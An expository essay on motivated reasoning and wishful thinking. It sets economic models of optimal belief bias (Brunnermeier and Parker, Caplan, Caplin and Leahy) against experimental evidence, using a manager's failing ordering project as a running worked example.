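# Comforting beliefs, self-image and face-saving: why people hold on to error, and whether it can be rational

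## What beliefs do for a person, and two meanings of "rational"

People often keep a belief after the evidence has turned against it, and many of these beliefs comfort them, flatter them or spare them embarrassment. Psychologists use the term motivated reasoning for thinking steered by a wish to reach a particular conclusion rather than an accurate one. Francis Bacon described the habit in 1620. Experiments on it multiplied after 1957, when the psychologist Leon Festinger proposed that people adjust their attitudes to fit what they have already said and done. Economists have since built models in which people value some beliefs for their own sake, and philosophers argue over whether the benefits of holding a belief can ever be a good reason to hold it.

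Suppose a manager at a furniture company persuaded the directors a year ago to pay for a new online ordering system instead of backing a colleague's proposal, and she has run the project since. This morning an outside auditor reported to her on the trial in two shops. Orders are going missing, staff have gone back to paper, and costs are over budget.

She relies on her belief that the system will work when she decides whether to ask for more money or close the project down. It also feels good, because she looks forward to the launch and sees herself as someone with the judgement to pick a winner. The directors take her confidence as a sign that the project is sound, and they would notice if she lost it. In *Mindful Economics*, Bénabou and Tirole (2016) sort such benefits into affective ones, which improve how a person sees herself or her future, and functional ones, which help her reach a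 goal, for instance by keeping her at a hard task or by convincing others. Economists model the affective kind as belief-based utility, meaning satisfaction or distress that comes from holding a belief, apart from any action it leads to. One example is anticipatory utility, the pleasure of looking forward to something.

### Two standards

Whether the manager is irrational to go on believing in her project depends on which kind of rationality is meant. Epistemic rationality means believing in proportion to the evidence. Instrumental rationality means choosing what best serves one's own goals, all things considered. The two often agree because accurate beliefs lead to better choices. But suppose a contract obliges the company to finish the system whatever the auditor finds. For the next six months, an accurate view of its prospects would change nothing the manager does and would make her lose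 a lot of sleep. Epistemic rationality would still require her to lower her estimate, but she may serve her goals better by not doing so.

Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, make much the same distinction between the accuracy of a belief and its adaptiveness, and see no necessary connection between the two. They add that experiments can establish whether people follow a given rule of reasoning, but not whether they ought to. Researchers who call a bias irrational should therefore state which standard they are using.

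For the epistemic standard the usual benchmark is Bayesian updating, which revises a probability by weighing the prior belief against how likely the new evidence was. For a hypothesis H and evidence E, Bayes' rule is:

P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) ÷ [P(E given H) × P(H) + P(E given not-H) × P(not-H)]

Say the manager starts out 70% confident that the system will work. Even a working system can do badly in a trial, so she estimates that a working system would produce a bad report 20% of the time and a failing one 60% of the time. The top line is then 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, the bottom line is 0.14 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.32, and her new probability is 0.14 ÷ 0.32, or about 44%. The bad report should make her less confident in the system, but not certain that it will fail.

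### Why free information cannot hurt, until beliefs carry feelings

Suppose it is a day earlier, when she hasn't yet opened the report, and she can still cancel. Continuing will earn the company $100,000 if the system works and lose it $100,000 if it doesn't. Canceling earns nothing. Should she read the report if reading it is free? The table shows each payoff multiplied by its probability, in thousands of dollars.

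| | Report turns out good (68% likely) | Report turns out bad (32% likely) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go on | +44 | −4 | +40 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without the report she has to pick one row, and the better row is worth 40. With the report she can pick the better cell in each column, going on after good news and stopping after bad, which is worth 44. Whatever the numbers, the best cells of all the columns add up to at least as much as the best single row, because she can always ignore the report and pick the same row in every column.

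The statistician I. J. Good published the general proof in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, shows that others had got there before him, among them Frank Ramsey in an unpublished note and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson in a paper of 1931. In Good's notation the core of it is one inequality, where j runs over the available acts and k over the possible findings:

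Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k)

The two sides are equal only when the same act is best whatever the findings. The proof also assumes that the person updates by Bayes' rule and then picks the best act, and that observing does not itself change what is at stake.

Good's result assumes that payoffs depend only on which act the person chooses and which hypothesis is true, not on what she believes in the meantime. It can fail when beliefs affect how she feels. Suppose the manager is at ease as long as she thinks success more likely than not, and that this ease is worth $20,000 to her over the months before the outcome is known. A bad report would lower her estimate to 44% and end that ease. Reading the report therefore carries a 32% chance of losing $20,000, an expected cost of $6,400. If she counts the company's money as her own, she gains only $4,000 from a better decision, so she does better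 to leave the envelope shut.

A Bayesian cannot expect new evidence to lower her confidence on average. A good report would raise the manager's confidence from 70% to 82% and a bad one would lower it to 44%, but weighted by their likelihood, these average to the original 70%. If her comfort rose and fell in proportion to her confidence, reading the report would, on average, leave her comfort unchanged. She refuses to read it because each point of confidence lost would hurt her more than each point gained would please her.

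Bénabou and Tirole point to people at risk of Huntington's disease or HIV who decline a test even when it is free, accurate and anonymous. Avoiding information breaks no rule of updating, because a manager who has not read the report still has evidence that supports 70% confidence. Once she has read it, she needs some other way to stay at 70%.

### Wanting to believe, within reason

A person cannot simply decide to believe something. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990), the most influential account of the subject, distinguishes two kinds of goal that people bring to a question. A person with an accuracy goal wants the right answer, whatever it is, while a person with a directional goal wants a particular answer. Both goals work by influencing which memories, beliefs and rules of inference the person calls up.

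Accuracy goals tend to make people think harder. People who expected to justify their judgements to others relied less on first impressions and ethnic stereotypes. In the experiments that varied the timing, expecting this helped only if people were told before they saw the information. But more effort does not always improve judgement. In one experiment, people who expected to justify themselves gave more weight to irrelevant details, apparently because they were trying harder to use all the information they had.

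Kunda argued that people with a directional goal still try to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and they reach the conclusion they want only if they can find support for it. They keep up an "illusion of objectivity", a phrase she took from Pyszczynski and Greenberg, because they do not notice that their goal has shaped their search. A trivia-game experiment by Klein and Kunda shows that such a goal can bias how people judge evidence without letting them ignore it. Participants watched a man get a perfect score on history questions. Those who expected to play against him rated his ability lower than those who expected him as a partner, and they thought luck mattered more and the average student was better at the game. Yet even his future opponents rated him above average.

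So the manager has some room to doubt the report. She can recall that the trial fell in the busiest month, that two shops are a small sample, and that the auditor has been wrong before. All of this may be true, but she probably would not have looked for it after a good report. If the whole system had collapsed in front of the directors, she would have had much less room for doubt.

### Motive or strong prior?

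An observer who watches her do this will find it hard to tell whether a motive is at work, a problem the field has faced for half a century. Kunda recounts that critics in the 1970s showed they could explain every supposed demonstration of motivated reasoning without any motive. People might draw flattering conclusions simply because their existing beliefs made those conclusions more plausible.

These examples show how serious the objection is. A colleague who honestly began at 90% and read the same report in the same way would end at 75% by Bayes' rule, and would look stubborn. Someone who began at 70% but doubted the auditor, and thought a bad report would turn up 40% of the time even for a working system, would end at 61%. A manager who also began at 70% and trusted the auditor, but badly wanted the project to succeed, might end at 61% too. An observer who knew only where these last two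 people started and finished could not tell which one doubted the auditor and which one was hoping for success.

Druckman and McGrath (2018), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, call this the observational equivalence problem. A sceptic who dismisses a scientific report on the climate may be protecting a belief, or may sincerely distrust scientists. A more trusted messenger should help if the problem is distrust, but may do nothing if the sceptic is protecting a belief. The preprint *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent* shows formally that, under one natural way of modelling belief, every motivated reasoner has a "Fully Bayesian Equivalent" whose beliefs match after any piece of news. In that case, researchers cannot detect motive by comparing how people with different priors respond to information, or rule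 it out by showing that a Bayesian model fits the responses.

Experimenters have tried to get round this problem. Kunda had women and men read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little, but only when the article described the danger as serious. Men who consumed a lot showed no such resistance, though they presumably held the same prior beliefs about coffee. If they did, this is decent evidence for a motive. Celniker and Ditto, in a 2024 study that Hutmacher and colleagues describe, separately measured what participants believed about a policy and what they wanted to be true, and found that both biased their judgements of a study's quality. A sceptic can still reply that the wish may have produced the belief.

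A cleverer test uses the order in which people receive information. Under Bayes' rule, the order of two pieces of information does not affect a person's final belief, whereas a wish can only affect how she interprets evidence that comes after it. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, asked 1,500 Americans about real ballot measures and varied whether they learned which party's politicians backed a measure before or after reading a reason for or against it. The order made no detectable difference. In another experiment, they told participants to argue for or against a measure. When participants learned their side only after reading the information, those arguing in favour were about 7% more likely to back the measure than those arguing against. When they knew their side beforehand, the gap was nearly 12%. The manager is in a similar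 position to this second group, since she will have to defend her project to the directors. An order test cannot detect the effect of a wish that had already shaped a person's beliefs before the experiment began.

### Signs of a motivated belief

Bénabou and Tirole propose three signs that distinguish motivated beliefs from ordinary mistakes when a clean experiment isn't available. One is that the error favours the person's interests. If someone insecure about her talents merely tended to confirm what she already thought, she would read ambiguous feedback as more bad news. They report that this is rare outside clinical depression and that most people read such feedback favourably. The error can also go the other way when modesty helps, as when an athlete puts past wins down to luck in order to keep training. This sign is the most useful of the three, but prior beliefs can produce the same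 pattern. Students who assume they are healthier than average have an honest reason to doubt a test that finds something wrong with them.

Another sign of motivated belief is that skill does not protect against it. Education and analytic ability reduce many errors, but Bénabou and Tirole cite work by Dan Kahan and colleagues in which the most numerate and reflective participants were the most likely to explain away unwelcome evidence on charged subjects such as gun control. Kunda had speculated in 1990 that extra effort might help people build better excuses. Other researchers dispute the finding. *Bayesian or biased?* compared participants' final political beliefs with an unbiased Bayesian benchmark and found that more analytic thinkers were closer to it. Hutmacher and colleagues list studies on both sides, along with recent ones that find no stable personal differences. Analytic ability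 is therefore not a good reason to assume that someone is either protected from this bias or more prone to it.

The remaining mark is anger at being challenged. Bénabou and Tirole argue that someone who only wanted the truth would welcome more data, and so would someone who reasoned badly but had no stake in the answer, yet people often respond with outrage when their religion, morality or politics is challenged. They offer this more as an observation than as an experimental result, and it seems easy to read too much into it. If the manager snaps at the auditor, she may be protecting her project, or she may honestly think the auditor did a careless job that could end her team's work.

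Rigoli (2026), in *Bayes or Pascal?*, calls the dispute over how much motive contributes to belief far from settled and offers a model with room for both sides. The mind first unconsciously works out the probabilities that Bayes' rule prescribes. It then adopts whichever hypothesis has the higher expected value to hold, much as Pascal recommended believing in God because of what one stood to gain, and the person experiences the result as a plain belief. Suppose the manager's probability of success is 44%. Believing in the project is worth 10 to her if it works and 4 if it fails, since she at least keeps her standing for a while. Believing it doomed is worth 6 if it fails and nothing if it works. Believing in the project then has an expected value of about 6.6, against about 3.4 for believing it doomed, so she believes in a project that she has unconsciously judged more likely to fail. Rigoli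 caps how large these values can get, which keeps people from believing absurdities however much they would gain by it, much as the need for a reasonable case does in Kunda's account.

A model with this many adjustable values can fit almost any belief after the fact, as Rigoli partly concedes, and it will not solve the identification problem until someone measures the values independently of the beliefs. It does make one risky prediction, which is that hope alone should not change a belief. If the manager merely hopes that the system works, success is worth more to her whichever belief she holds, so the extra value cancels out when the two beliefs are compared. Only how bad it would be to be wrong in one direction or the other should shift her belief. Many accounts of wishful thinking hold that hope alone is enough.

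## The trade-off between comfort and accuracy

The manager has now read the auditor's report, and the evidence supports a 44% chance that the ordering system will work. If she believed it was 54%, she would enjoy the next few months more, but she might spend more on the system than she should. In *Optimal Expectations*, the economists Brunnermeier and Parker (2005) looked for the beliefs that, given this trade-off, would make a person happiest on average over her whole life.

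### How the model works

Brunnermeier and Parker's model includes anticipatory utility, the satisfaction people get now from what they expect later, so someone who overestimates her future income is happier today than someone who estimates it correctly. They also assume that people act on their beliefs, so nobody can enjoy the thought of being rich next year while saving as if she will be poor. Finally, they assume that a person holds the beliefs that maximize her average satisfaction over all periods. They call these beliefs optimal expectations.

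In the simplest case the person makes a decision in one period and lives with the result in the next. Her well-being is then:

W = ½ Ê[u] + ½ E[u]

Here u is her satisfaction with the result. Ê[u] is the satisfaction she expects, given the probabilities she believes, and it measures the pleasure of looking forward in the first period. E[u] is her average satisfaction under the true probabilities. Both depend on the same decision, the one that looks best to her given her beliefs.

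The second half uses the true probabilities because they determine how her life will go. If only that half counted, accurate beliefs would be best, since they lead to the best decision. In this model, any change optimism makes to her decision is therefore a loss, and only the pleasure of looking forward can make up for it.

The one firm limit on her beliefs is that she cannot give any chance to something impossible, so she can be sure of winning a lottery only if she has a ticket. Her initial beliefs are set once, and she then revises them by Bayes' rule. In effect she has an optimistic prior, so an observer who checked only how she responds to news would find nothing wrong.

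### Why a little optimism is nearly free

Suppose the directors let the manager decide how many of the company's 100 shops will get the system. If it works, each shop that has it will earn an extra $2,000, and if it fails, none will. She starts with the shops that are easiest to equip, and installing the system in n shops costs $10 × n². With these figures, expected profit is highest when the number of shops equals the percentage chance that the system works. The true chance is 44%, so she should choose 44 shops.

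| Chance she believes | Shops she chooses | True expected profit | Cost of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44% | 44 | $19,360 | $0 |
| 45% | 45 | $19,350 | $10 |
| 54% | 54 | $18,360 | $1,000 |
| 64% | 64 | $15,360 | $4,000 |

A bias of one percentage point costs the company $10, and a bias ten times as large costs $1,000. The small bias costs little because the 45th shop costs $890 to equip and brings in $880 on average, whereas the 64th costs $1,270 and brings in the same amount.

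If each extra point of confidence feels about as good as the last, ten points of bias bring about ten times the pleasure of one. Economists call this gain first-order because it grows in proportion to the bias. The loss from optimism is second-order, meaning it grows with the square of the bias, so it is smaller than the gain when the bias is small enough. Brunnermeier and Parker's central result is that a little optimism is typically better than none, because a small bias brings a first-order gain and only a second-order loss.

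To find the best amount, let b be the bias, meaning the believed probability minus the true one. Comfort is worth a × b and bad decisions cost c × b², so the net gain is:

ab − cb²

As the bias b grows, comfort increases at the rate a and the loss from bad decisions increases at the rate 2cb. The best bias is where the two rates are equal, b = a/(2c), and the net gain there is a²/(4c). With a = 1 and c = 5, the best bias is 0.10, or ten percentage points, which brings comfort worth 0.10 and a loss of 0.05, for a net gain of 0.05. At a bias of 0.20 the comfort and the loss cancel out, and beyond that the person would have been better off with an accurate belief. If mistakes are ten times as harmful (c = 50), the best bias falls to 0.01 and the net gain to 0.005.

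The optimal amount of bias is never zero, however serious the mistakes it causes. But people should be more accurate when more depends on their decisions. Brunnermeier and Parker point out that weather forecasters and professional oddsmakers predict very accurately, while people in psychology experiments are most optimistic when their answers don't affect what they earn. These professionals differ from experiment participants in many other ways, though, so experiments that vary the stakes are a better test.

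The result also depends heavily on how much comfort counts. If the manager in the shop example enjoys a dollar of expected profit as much as a dollar of real profit, the two-period formula implies that it is best for her to believe the system is certain to work. She would install it in all 100 shops, and the company would lose $12,000 on average, but she would spend the first period looking forward to a profit of $100,000. Greater confidence leads her to equip more shops, which gives her more profit to look forward to. If anticipation made up a tenth of her well-being instead of half, her best belief would be that the system has a 49.5% chance of working. The investors in the paper avoid such extremes because losing everything would be unbearable for them.

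Those investors overestimate the returns on whatever they have bet on. In one example, an asset has a 75% chance of a modest gain and a 25% chance of a large loss. If everyone had accurate beliefs, nobody would hold it. With optimal expectations, 78% of investors put the chance of a gain at 82% and buy the asset, while the other 22% put it at 38% and bet against it. Both groups are equally optimistic about their own bets.

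### When the cost jumps

The smooth trade-off depends on a decision that can change gradually. The manager's original choice was only whether to go on or cancel, with $100,000 to win or lose, and she will go on only if she thinks success is more likely than not. Now suppose each point of confidence is worth $200 to her whatever she decides, because she likes to think she backed a good idea.

Moving from 44% to 50% would give her $1,200 of comfort at no cost, because she would still cancel. At 51% she would go on with the project, which loses $12,000 on average. Further optimism would add comfort without adding to that loss, since she could only go on once, so her best belief is either 50% or 100%. At $200 a point, the 56 points from 44% to 100% would bring $11,200 of comfort, which is less than the expected loss, so she should stop at 50%. At $300 a point they would bring $16,800, and she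 would be better off certain. A modest change in how much she values comfort can therefore move her best belief from 50% to 100%.

A small bias is no longer safe either. If the true chance were 49% and she believed 51%, she would gain $400 of comfort but cost the company $2,000 on average. The expected loss from crossing the threshold shrinks only in proportion to the true chance's distance from it, so the comfort is no longer sure to outweigh the loss.

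Brunnermeier and Parker found a similar jump in their model, in which a person with an uncertain income can exchange all of it for a guaranteed income of the same average size. If her income is only slightly risky, she does best to be optimistic and refuse, but if it is very risky, her best beliefs switch to more realistic ones and she accepts. A person who accepts may then start life less happy than someone who never had the offer, because she has given up a rosier view of the future. On average, though, her life as a whole goes at least as well.

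### Workers who play down danger

George Akerlof and William Dickens described a similar trade-off in 1982. *Wishful Thinking* (Caplin and Leahy, 2019) retells their example of a worker who takes a job in a hazardous industry and fears an accident. He can reduce his fear by persuading himself that an accident is unlikely, but then he may not bother with safety equipment.

Suppose he has a 2% chance each year of an injury that would cost him $100,000, and his fear is as bad for him as losing $800 a year. While no safety equipment exists, denial saves him the $800 and doesn't change what he does. Then a device that removes the risk goes on sale for $1,000 a year. A worker who knows the true risk buys it and stops being afraid. A worker who has convinced himself that the risk is 0.5% thinks the device isn't worth the money and goes without it, which leaves him $1,000 a year worse off on average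 than the first worker. If he had already been in denial for five years, four years without the device would cancel the $4,000 he had gained.

When the workers in Akerlof and Dickens's model choose an industry, their beliefs about its danger are accurate, and they know that they will play down the danger later. Akerlof and Dickens saw this as a reason for government intervention, because workers who play down the danger will buy too little safety equipment.

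Surveys suggest that workers have a fairly good idea of which jobs are dangerous. Econlib, an economics website, describes a study of 496 workers. In industries with five or fewer disabling injuries per million hours worked, 24% of the workers considered their jobs dangerous. In industries with forty or more, such as logging and meat products, all the workers did. Viscusi and O'Connor (1984) report earlier work by Viscusi in which perceived risk also rose with actual risk, and workers who saw risks in their jobs received compensation for them.

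This counts against the idea that workers in dangerous jobs deny the danger outright. It doesn't rule out milder denial, since a logger can call his job dangerous and still underestimate his own chance of injury by half. Extra pay for dangerous work also fits the model, because in the model workers know the risk when they choose an industry. A better test would be to ask the same people to estimate the risk in numbers before they took the job and again some years later.

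### Errors that cost the believer almost nothing

In Akerlof and Dickens's example, the worker suffers the consequences of his own mistake. The economist Bryan Caplan, in *Economists Versus the Public on Economic Policy*, considers mistaken beliefs that do almost no harm to the person who holds them. In his account, people indulge in more irrationality when it harms them less, which he calls rational irrationality. A surgeon might like to believe that he operates just as well drunk, but acting on that belief would bring lawsuits and drive away patients. The same surgeon can believe whatever he likes about economics when he votes, because his vote will almost certainly not change the result.

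Caplan gives a worked example. Suppose that restricting foreign trade would make every voter $1,000 worse off, but that each voter gets $10 worth of satisfaction from believing that the restrictions help. If p is the chance that her vote decides the election, a voter is better off with the false belief as long as:

−$1000 × p + $10 > 0

This holds whenever p is below 1%, and in a large election p is far below that. Every voter can therefore do what is best for herself by believing in the restrictions and voting for them, and yet each ends up $990 worse off. Caplan compares this to pollution, since each person gets the whole benefit of her own belief while others bear almost all of the cost.

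Caplan's evidence that voters' mistakes lean in one direction comes from a 1996 survey in which 250 economists with doctorates and 1,510 randomly chosen Americans answered the same questions. The two groups' answers differed significantly on 34 of 37 questions. For example, the public was much more pessimistic about trade and much more worried about new technology destroying jobs. Caplan argues that ignorance alone would produce random errors, which would mostly cancel out in a large electorate.

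But ignorance can also bias people in one direction without comforting them. A closed factory is easier to notice than slightly cheaper goods in every shop, so people who know little economics may all undervalue trade for the same reason. The gap between economists and the most educated members of the public was only 77% as large as the gap between economists and people of average education, which is at least consistent with this. Some errors don't look comforting either. The public thought living standards had fallen over the previous twenty years and doubted that the next generation would be better off. If these are motivated beliefs, they must offer something other than cheerfulness, such as someone to blame.

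The economist Tyler Cowen, quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Myth of the Rational Academic*, raised another objection. If irrational political beliefs do almost no harm to the voters who hold them, he asked, what stops voters from taking them to extremes? Many people believe in astrology, but few demand that their leaders use it. The formula a/(2c) has the same problem, because as c approaches zero, the best bias grows until it reaches certainty. Brunnermeier and Parker acknowledge that their model includes no direct penalty for departing from reality, and suggest that one could be added.

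In Caplin and Leahy's model, a person weighs the pleasure of a belief against its implausibility, measured by how far it departs from an unbiased expert's view. When there are two possible outcomes, she multiplies the true odds of the better one by a factor that depends on how much better it is. With a factor of 1.65, a 44% chance becomes 56%, but a 1% chance becomes only 1.6% and a 99% chance becomes 99.4%. Wishful thinking is therefore strongest when the outcome is uncertain, and a person cannot convince herself of something absurd even when the belief would never affect a decision. This is close to Kunda's view that people need a reasonable case for what they want to believe.

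The two models also predict different effects of higher stakes. In the simple formula, multiplying every payoff by ten multiplies both a and c by ten, so the best bias stays the same. People become more accurate only if their decisions start to matter more relative to their comfort. In Caplin and Leahy's model, people ignore the consequences of later mistakes, so higher stakes only give them more reason to hope. Making the good outcome ten times as attractive would raise the manager's 44% to about 99%.

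### Who does the choosing?

Finding the best belief requires knowing the true probability, but if the manager knew that the true chance was 44%, she could not sincerely believe it was 54%. Brunnermeier and Parker answer that the process is hard-wired and subconscious. People do not know that their beliefs may be biased, and cannot work back from them to the truth. In slides from a 2006 talk, they list several ways this could come about. Parents might shape a child's outlook, an unconscious process in the brain might rein in optimism, or people might behave as if they had chosen the best beliefs, whatever the real mechanism.

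These explanations are not equally convincing. Parents can bring up a cheerful child, but they cannot predict what she should believe about an ordering system thirty years later. An unconscious process could adjust her beliefs to each situation, but then part of her mind would need an accurate estimate that the rest lacked. Caplan's account has the same difficulty because it assumes that people "on some level" have a correct view of how much their errors would harm them. His surgeon must sense that operating drunk is dangerous in order to avoid believing that it is safe.

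Caplin and Leahy make a related criticism. They describe the person in these models as a divided self, who uses the true probabilities to judge beliefs and the false ones to judge actions. Brunnermeier and Parker separate the two judgments by having her settle her beliefs before she makes any other decision. Caplin and Leahy object that she then chooses her beliefs only once. This describes the manager poorly, since the temptation to believe something more comfortable came with the auditor's report. Brunnermeier and Parker do consider a version in which beliefs change each period to suit the new situation, but people in that version generally stop following Bayes' rule.

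Even if the process works perfectly, it is doubtful that it makes the manager rational. She fails the epistemic standard because she believes 54% when the evidence supports 44%. The belief does serve her goals, but instrumental rationality is a standard for choices, and she did not choose the belief. She thinks that 54% is the right figure and that ten more shops are good business. If she found out where the figure came from, she could hardly go on believing it. Similarly, a fever can help a patient recover without making him rational. The model is a good argument that a false belief can leave a person better off, but a much weaker argument that she is rational to hold it. Philosophers disagree about whether the benefit could itself be a reason to believe.

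Brunnermeier and Parker assume, rather than show, that beliefs maximise well-being, and work out what would follow. They argue that evolution need not eliminate optimists, because optimal expectations become more accurate when mistakes do more harm, taking risks often brings gains, and happier people tend to be healthier. This is reason to expect some optimism to survive, but it does not follow that people have the best amount of it. Bénabou and Tirole also think that people trade accuracy against desirability, but they warn that self-deception can become a "self-trap" that leaves a person worse off.

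The two-period formula also leaves out disappointment. In the second period the manager's satisfaction depends only on what she gets, not on what she had expected. If each unit of bias also reduced her satisfaction by 0.4 through disappointment when she learned the truth, the best bias in the earlier example with a = 1 and c = 5 would fall from 0.10 to 0.06. If disappointment hurt more than anticipation pleased, she would do best to be a pessimist. Caplin and Leahy borrowed their cost of distorting beliefs from Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent, who used it to model people as cautious pessimists. Caplin and Leahy accept that there is psychological evidence for both optimism and pessimism, and leave it to future research to find out when each applies.

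Kfir Eliaz and Ran Spiegler raised a different problem in 2003. They showed, as Brunnermeier and Parker acknowledge, that if people get utility from looking forward, it is harder to infer what they want from their choices, especially choices about whether to acquire information. Under optimal expectations, for example, the manager could be better off without the auditor's report, because it may leave her less room for optimism. Yet she would never refuse to read it, since she thinks her beliefs are accurate and sees only that the report could help her decide. An observer who judged her interests by her choices would conclude that the report was good for her, even if it lowered her well-being as the model measures it. The model therefore cannot explain why people at risk of Huntington's disease decline a free test without some further feature, such as the sudden loss of ease that gave the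 manager reason to leave the envelope shut.

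## Tests of whether fear and hope distort belief

Outside the laboratory, it is hard to tell whether people give up accuracy for comfort, because those who want something to be true usually differ in other ways from those who don't. A good experiment would show the same person the same kind of evidence many times and change only what she wanted to be true.

### A pattern that may bring a shock

*Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) tested whether anxiety distorts belief in five experiments with 1,714 people. For the first, 60 volunteers came to a laboratory in Amsterdam and wore an electrode on one wrist. A striped patch appeared on a screen for 0.15 seconds, and they had to say whether it tilted left or right. They knew beforehand that one of the two tilts was dangerous. Whenever a patch tilted that way, they had a one-in-three chance of an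 electric shock within eight seconds, at a strength they had rated as painful. Their answers could not prevent the shock, and correct answers could earn them money, so they had reason to report the tilt accurately. The dangerous tilt was sometimes left and sometimes right, so a habit of answering "left" could not distort the result.

The researchers measured wishful thinking as accuracy on safe patterns minus accuracy on dangerous ones. Suppose a volunteer sees 70 of every 100 patterns clearly and guesses the rest. If she guesses at random, she gets 85% right on both safe and dangerous patterns, and her score is 0. If she answers "safe" whenever she is unsure, she gets 100% of the safe patterns right but only 70% of the dangerous ones, and her score is 30.

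In the next three experiments, which ran online, participants received money at the start and risked losing some of it each time the threatening pattern appeared.

| Experiment | People | Task | Threat | Wishful thinking (points) | Accuracy bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | Tilt of one patch | Electric shock | 4.1 | €1 or €20 |
| 2 | 221 | Tilt of one patch | Loss of money | 16.5 | £0.10 or £8 |
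| 3 | 426 | Overall tilt of eight patches | Loss of money | 4.3 | £0.05 or £10 |
| 4 | 407 | More red or more blue among 100 dots | Loss of money | 8.5 | £0.05 or £10 |

Across the four experiments, people identified 78.1% of the safe patterns and 69.8% of the threatening ones. Guessing would score 50%, so the threat removed almost a third of people's accuracy above chance. The effect was four times as large in one experiment as in another, and the researchers warn against using these figures to predict its size elsewhere.

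Participants in the shock experiment also stated how confident they were, under a payment rule that rewarded honesty, to check whether they believed their answers or just found it pleasanter to press the "safe" key. On average they put the chance that they had just seen a dangerous pattern at 48.6%, when the true rate was 50%. The error is small, but a Bayesian's average belief should match the true rate. A difference in prior beliefs cannot explain the error, because the same people saw the same tilts, with the danger linked first to one tilt and then to the other.

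Some participants may have thought that answering "safe" would protect them, although the instructions said it would not. When asked after the online experiments, 81% correctly said that their answers had no effect on their losses. Their average score was 8.3, against 9.7 for the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. If fear had simply distracted people, they should have done clearly better when nothing was at stake. In the two online experiments that included such trials, accuracy on them fell between accuracy on the safe and the threatening patterns.

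Wishful thinking grew as the patterns became harder to read. In the shock experiment it was about 2.5 points for the easy and medium tilts and about 8 points for the hardest. The smaller effect could not be distinguished from chance. The other three experiments showed the same tendency. This fits Kunda's view that people reach the conclusion they want only if they can find some support for it.

### What a bigger bonus changed

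In the simple trade-off formula, the best bias is a/(2c), where a is the value of comfort and c the cost of mistakes. If the bonus were the only cost of a mistake, raising it from £0.10 to £8 would multiply c by 80 and shrink the bias to an eightieth. In the second experiment, wishful thinking was 16.6 points with the small bonus and 17.0 with the large one. A 20-fold increase in the first experiment and a 200-fold increase in the third made no significant difference either. Participants took longer to answer and reported concentrating harder when the bonus was larger, but they were no more accurate, perhaps because the patches had already vanished from the screen.

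The dots in the fourth experiment stayed on the screen for up to 40 seconds, so people could count them. Here the larger bonus did make people slightly more accurate, though it did not reduce wishful thinking overall. The roughly 9% of participants who said they always counted were right 88% of the time and showed no significant wishful thinking. The larger bonus reduced the bias among the 38% who sometimes counted but made no difference among the 53% who never did. This evidence is weaker than the main result because people chose whether to count, so the counters may have differed from the others in other ways besides effort.

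Engelmann and colleagues conclude that people do not weigh comfort against the consequences of being wrong when they form beliefs like these. They propose instead that people can deceive themselves freely up to a limit that depends on how unclear the evidence is, and cannot go beyond it. In that account, a bonus helps only if it leads people to get clearer evidence.

This is a serious problem for the claim that people adjust their optimism according to how much it could hurt them, at least for beliefs that form in a few seconds. The sums were small, though. The researchers estimate that in the second experiment, where the bias was strongest, wishful thinking about threatening patterns cost a participant about £0.87, or ten minutes' pay on the recruitment platform. People might also learn over many years to be more careful where mistakes hurt, yet not respond to a bonus announced a minute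 earlier. The experiments do not test that weaker claim.

Caplin and Leahy's model fits the bonus results better, because people in it ignore the consequences of later mistakes. But it also implies that a worse threat produces more wishful thinking. When the researchers raised the possible loss from £0.10 to £5, wishful thinking rose by only 2.7 points, which could be chance. This test was weaker than the 50-fold difference suggests, because even the loss of ten pence had worried people. Reported anxiety rose only from 3.4 to 4.2 on a five-point scale.

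Most earlier studies of accuracy incentives found similar results. According to the survey by Engelmann and colleagues, Simmons and Massey offered football fans up to $50 for accurate predictions and the fans still overrated their team, while Lench and Ditto found that incentives did not reduce people's optimism about misfortunes in their own lives. But Armor and Sackett found more optimism about hypothetical events than about real ones, and Zimmermann found that incentives reduced bias in what people remembered. If incentives work mainly by improving evidence, this may also explain why Brunnermeier and Parker's weather forecasters are accurate. They have plenty of data and soon find out whether they were right, which may matter more than the consequences of a mistake.

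### Gains and good news

In their fifth experiment, Engelmann and colleagues compared losses with gains in 600 people. Half started with £16 and lost £0.50 whenever they saw a patch with a certain tilt. The other half gained £0.50 each time, and both groups could expect to end up with £8. People facing losses showed about 14 points of wishful thinking, while those hoping for gains showed none and were about 5 points less accurate when the patch meant a gain.

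That apparent pessimism may be a form of insurance. Someone who answers "no gain" may still win the accuracy bonus if the gain doesn't come, so a cautious person might give that answer without believing it. Participants who described themselves as risk-seeking showed no significant pessimism, which supports this explanation. The same caution would lead people facing losses to answer "loss", so it cannot explain the wishful thinking in that group.

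Earlier experiments mostly used gains, and their results conflict. Guy Mayraz (2011), in a paper also called *Wishful Thinking*, showed people charts of an asset's past price and paid them for predicting a later one. Some also received an award that grew as the price rose, and others received one that shrank. Those who gained from high prices predicted higher prices than those who gained from low ones. The gap was smaller when the chart left less uncertainty, and it did not depend on how much people were paid for accuracy.

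Huseynov, Taylor and Martinez (2022), in *Farmers and Bakers*, tried to replicate Mayraz's experiment online with 181 people. Participants playing bakers, who buy wheat, predicted prices $427 higher on average than participants playing farmers, who sell it, whereas in Mayraz's experiment the farmers' predictions were £452 higher. The replication used different price data from Mayraz's and added a neutral group. The only payments the researchers describe are an $8 fee and a $10 reward for accuracy, so the farmers may have had little real stake in high prices. The replication therefore casts doubt on Mayraz's result without overturning it. The researchers also asked cattle producers to predict bull prices. The producers were optimistic, but the bias disappeared when they saw breeding data.

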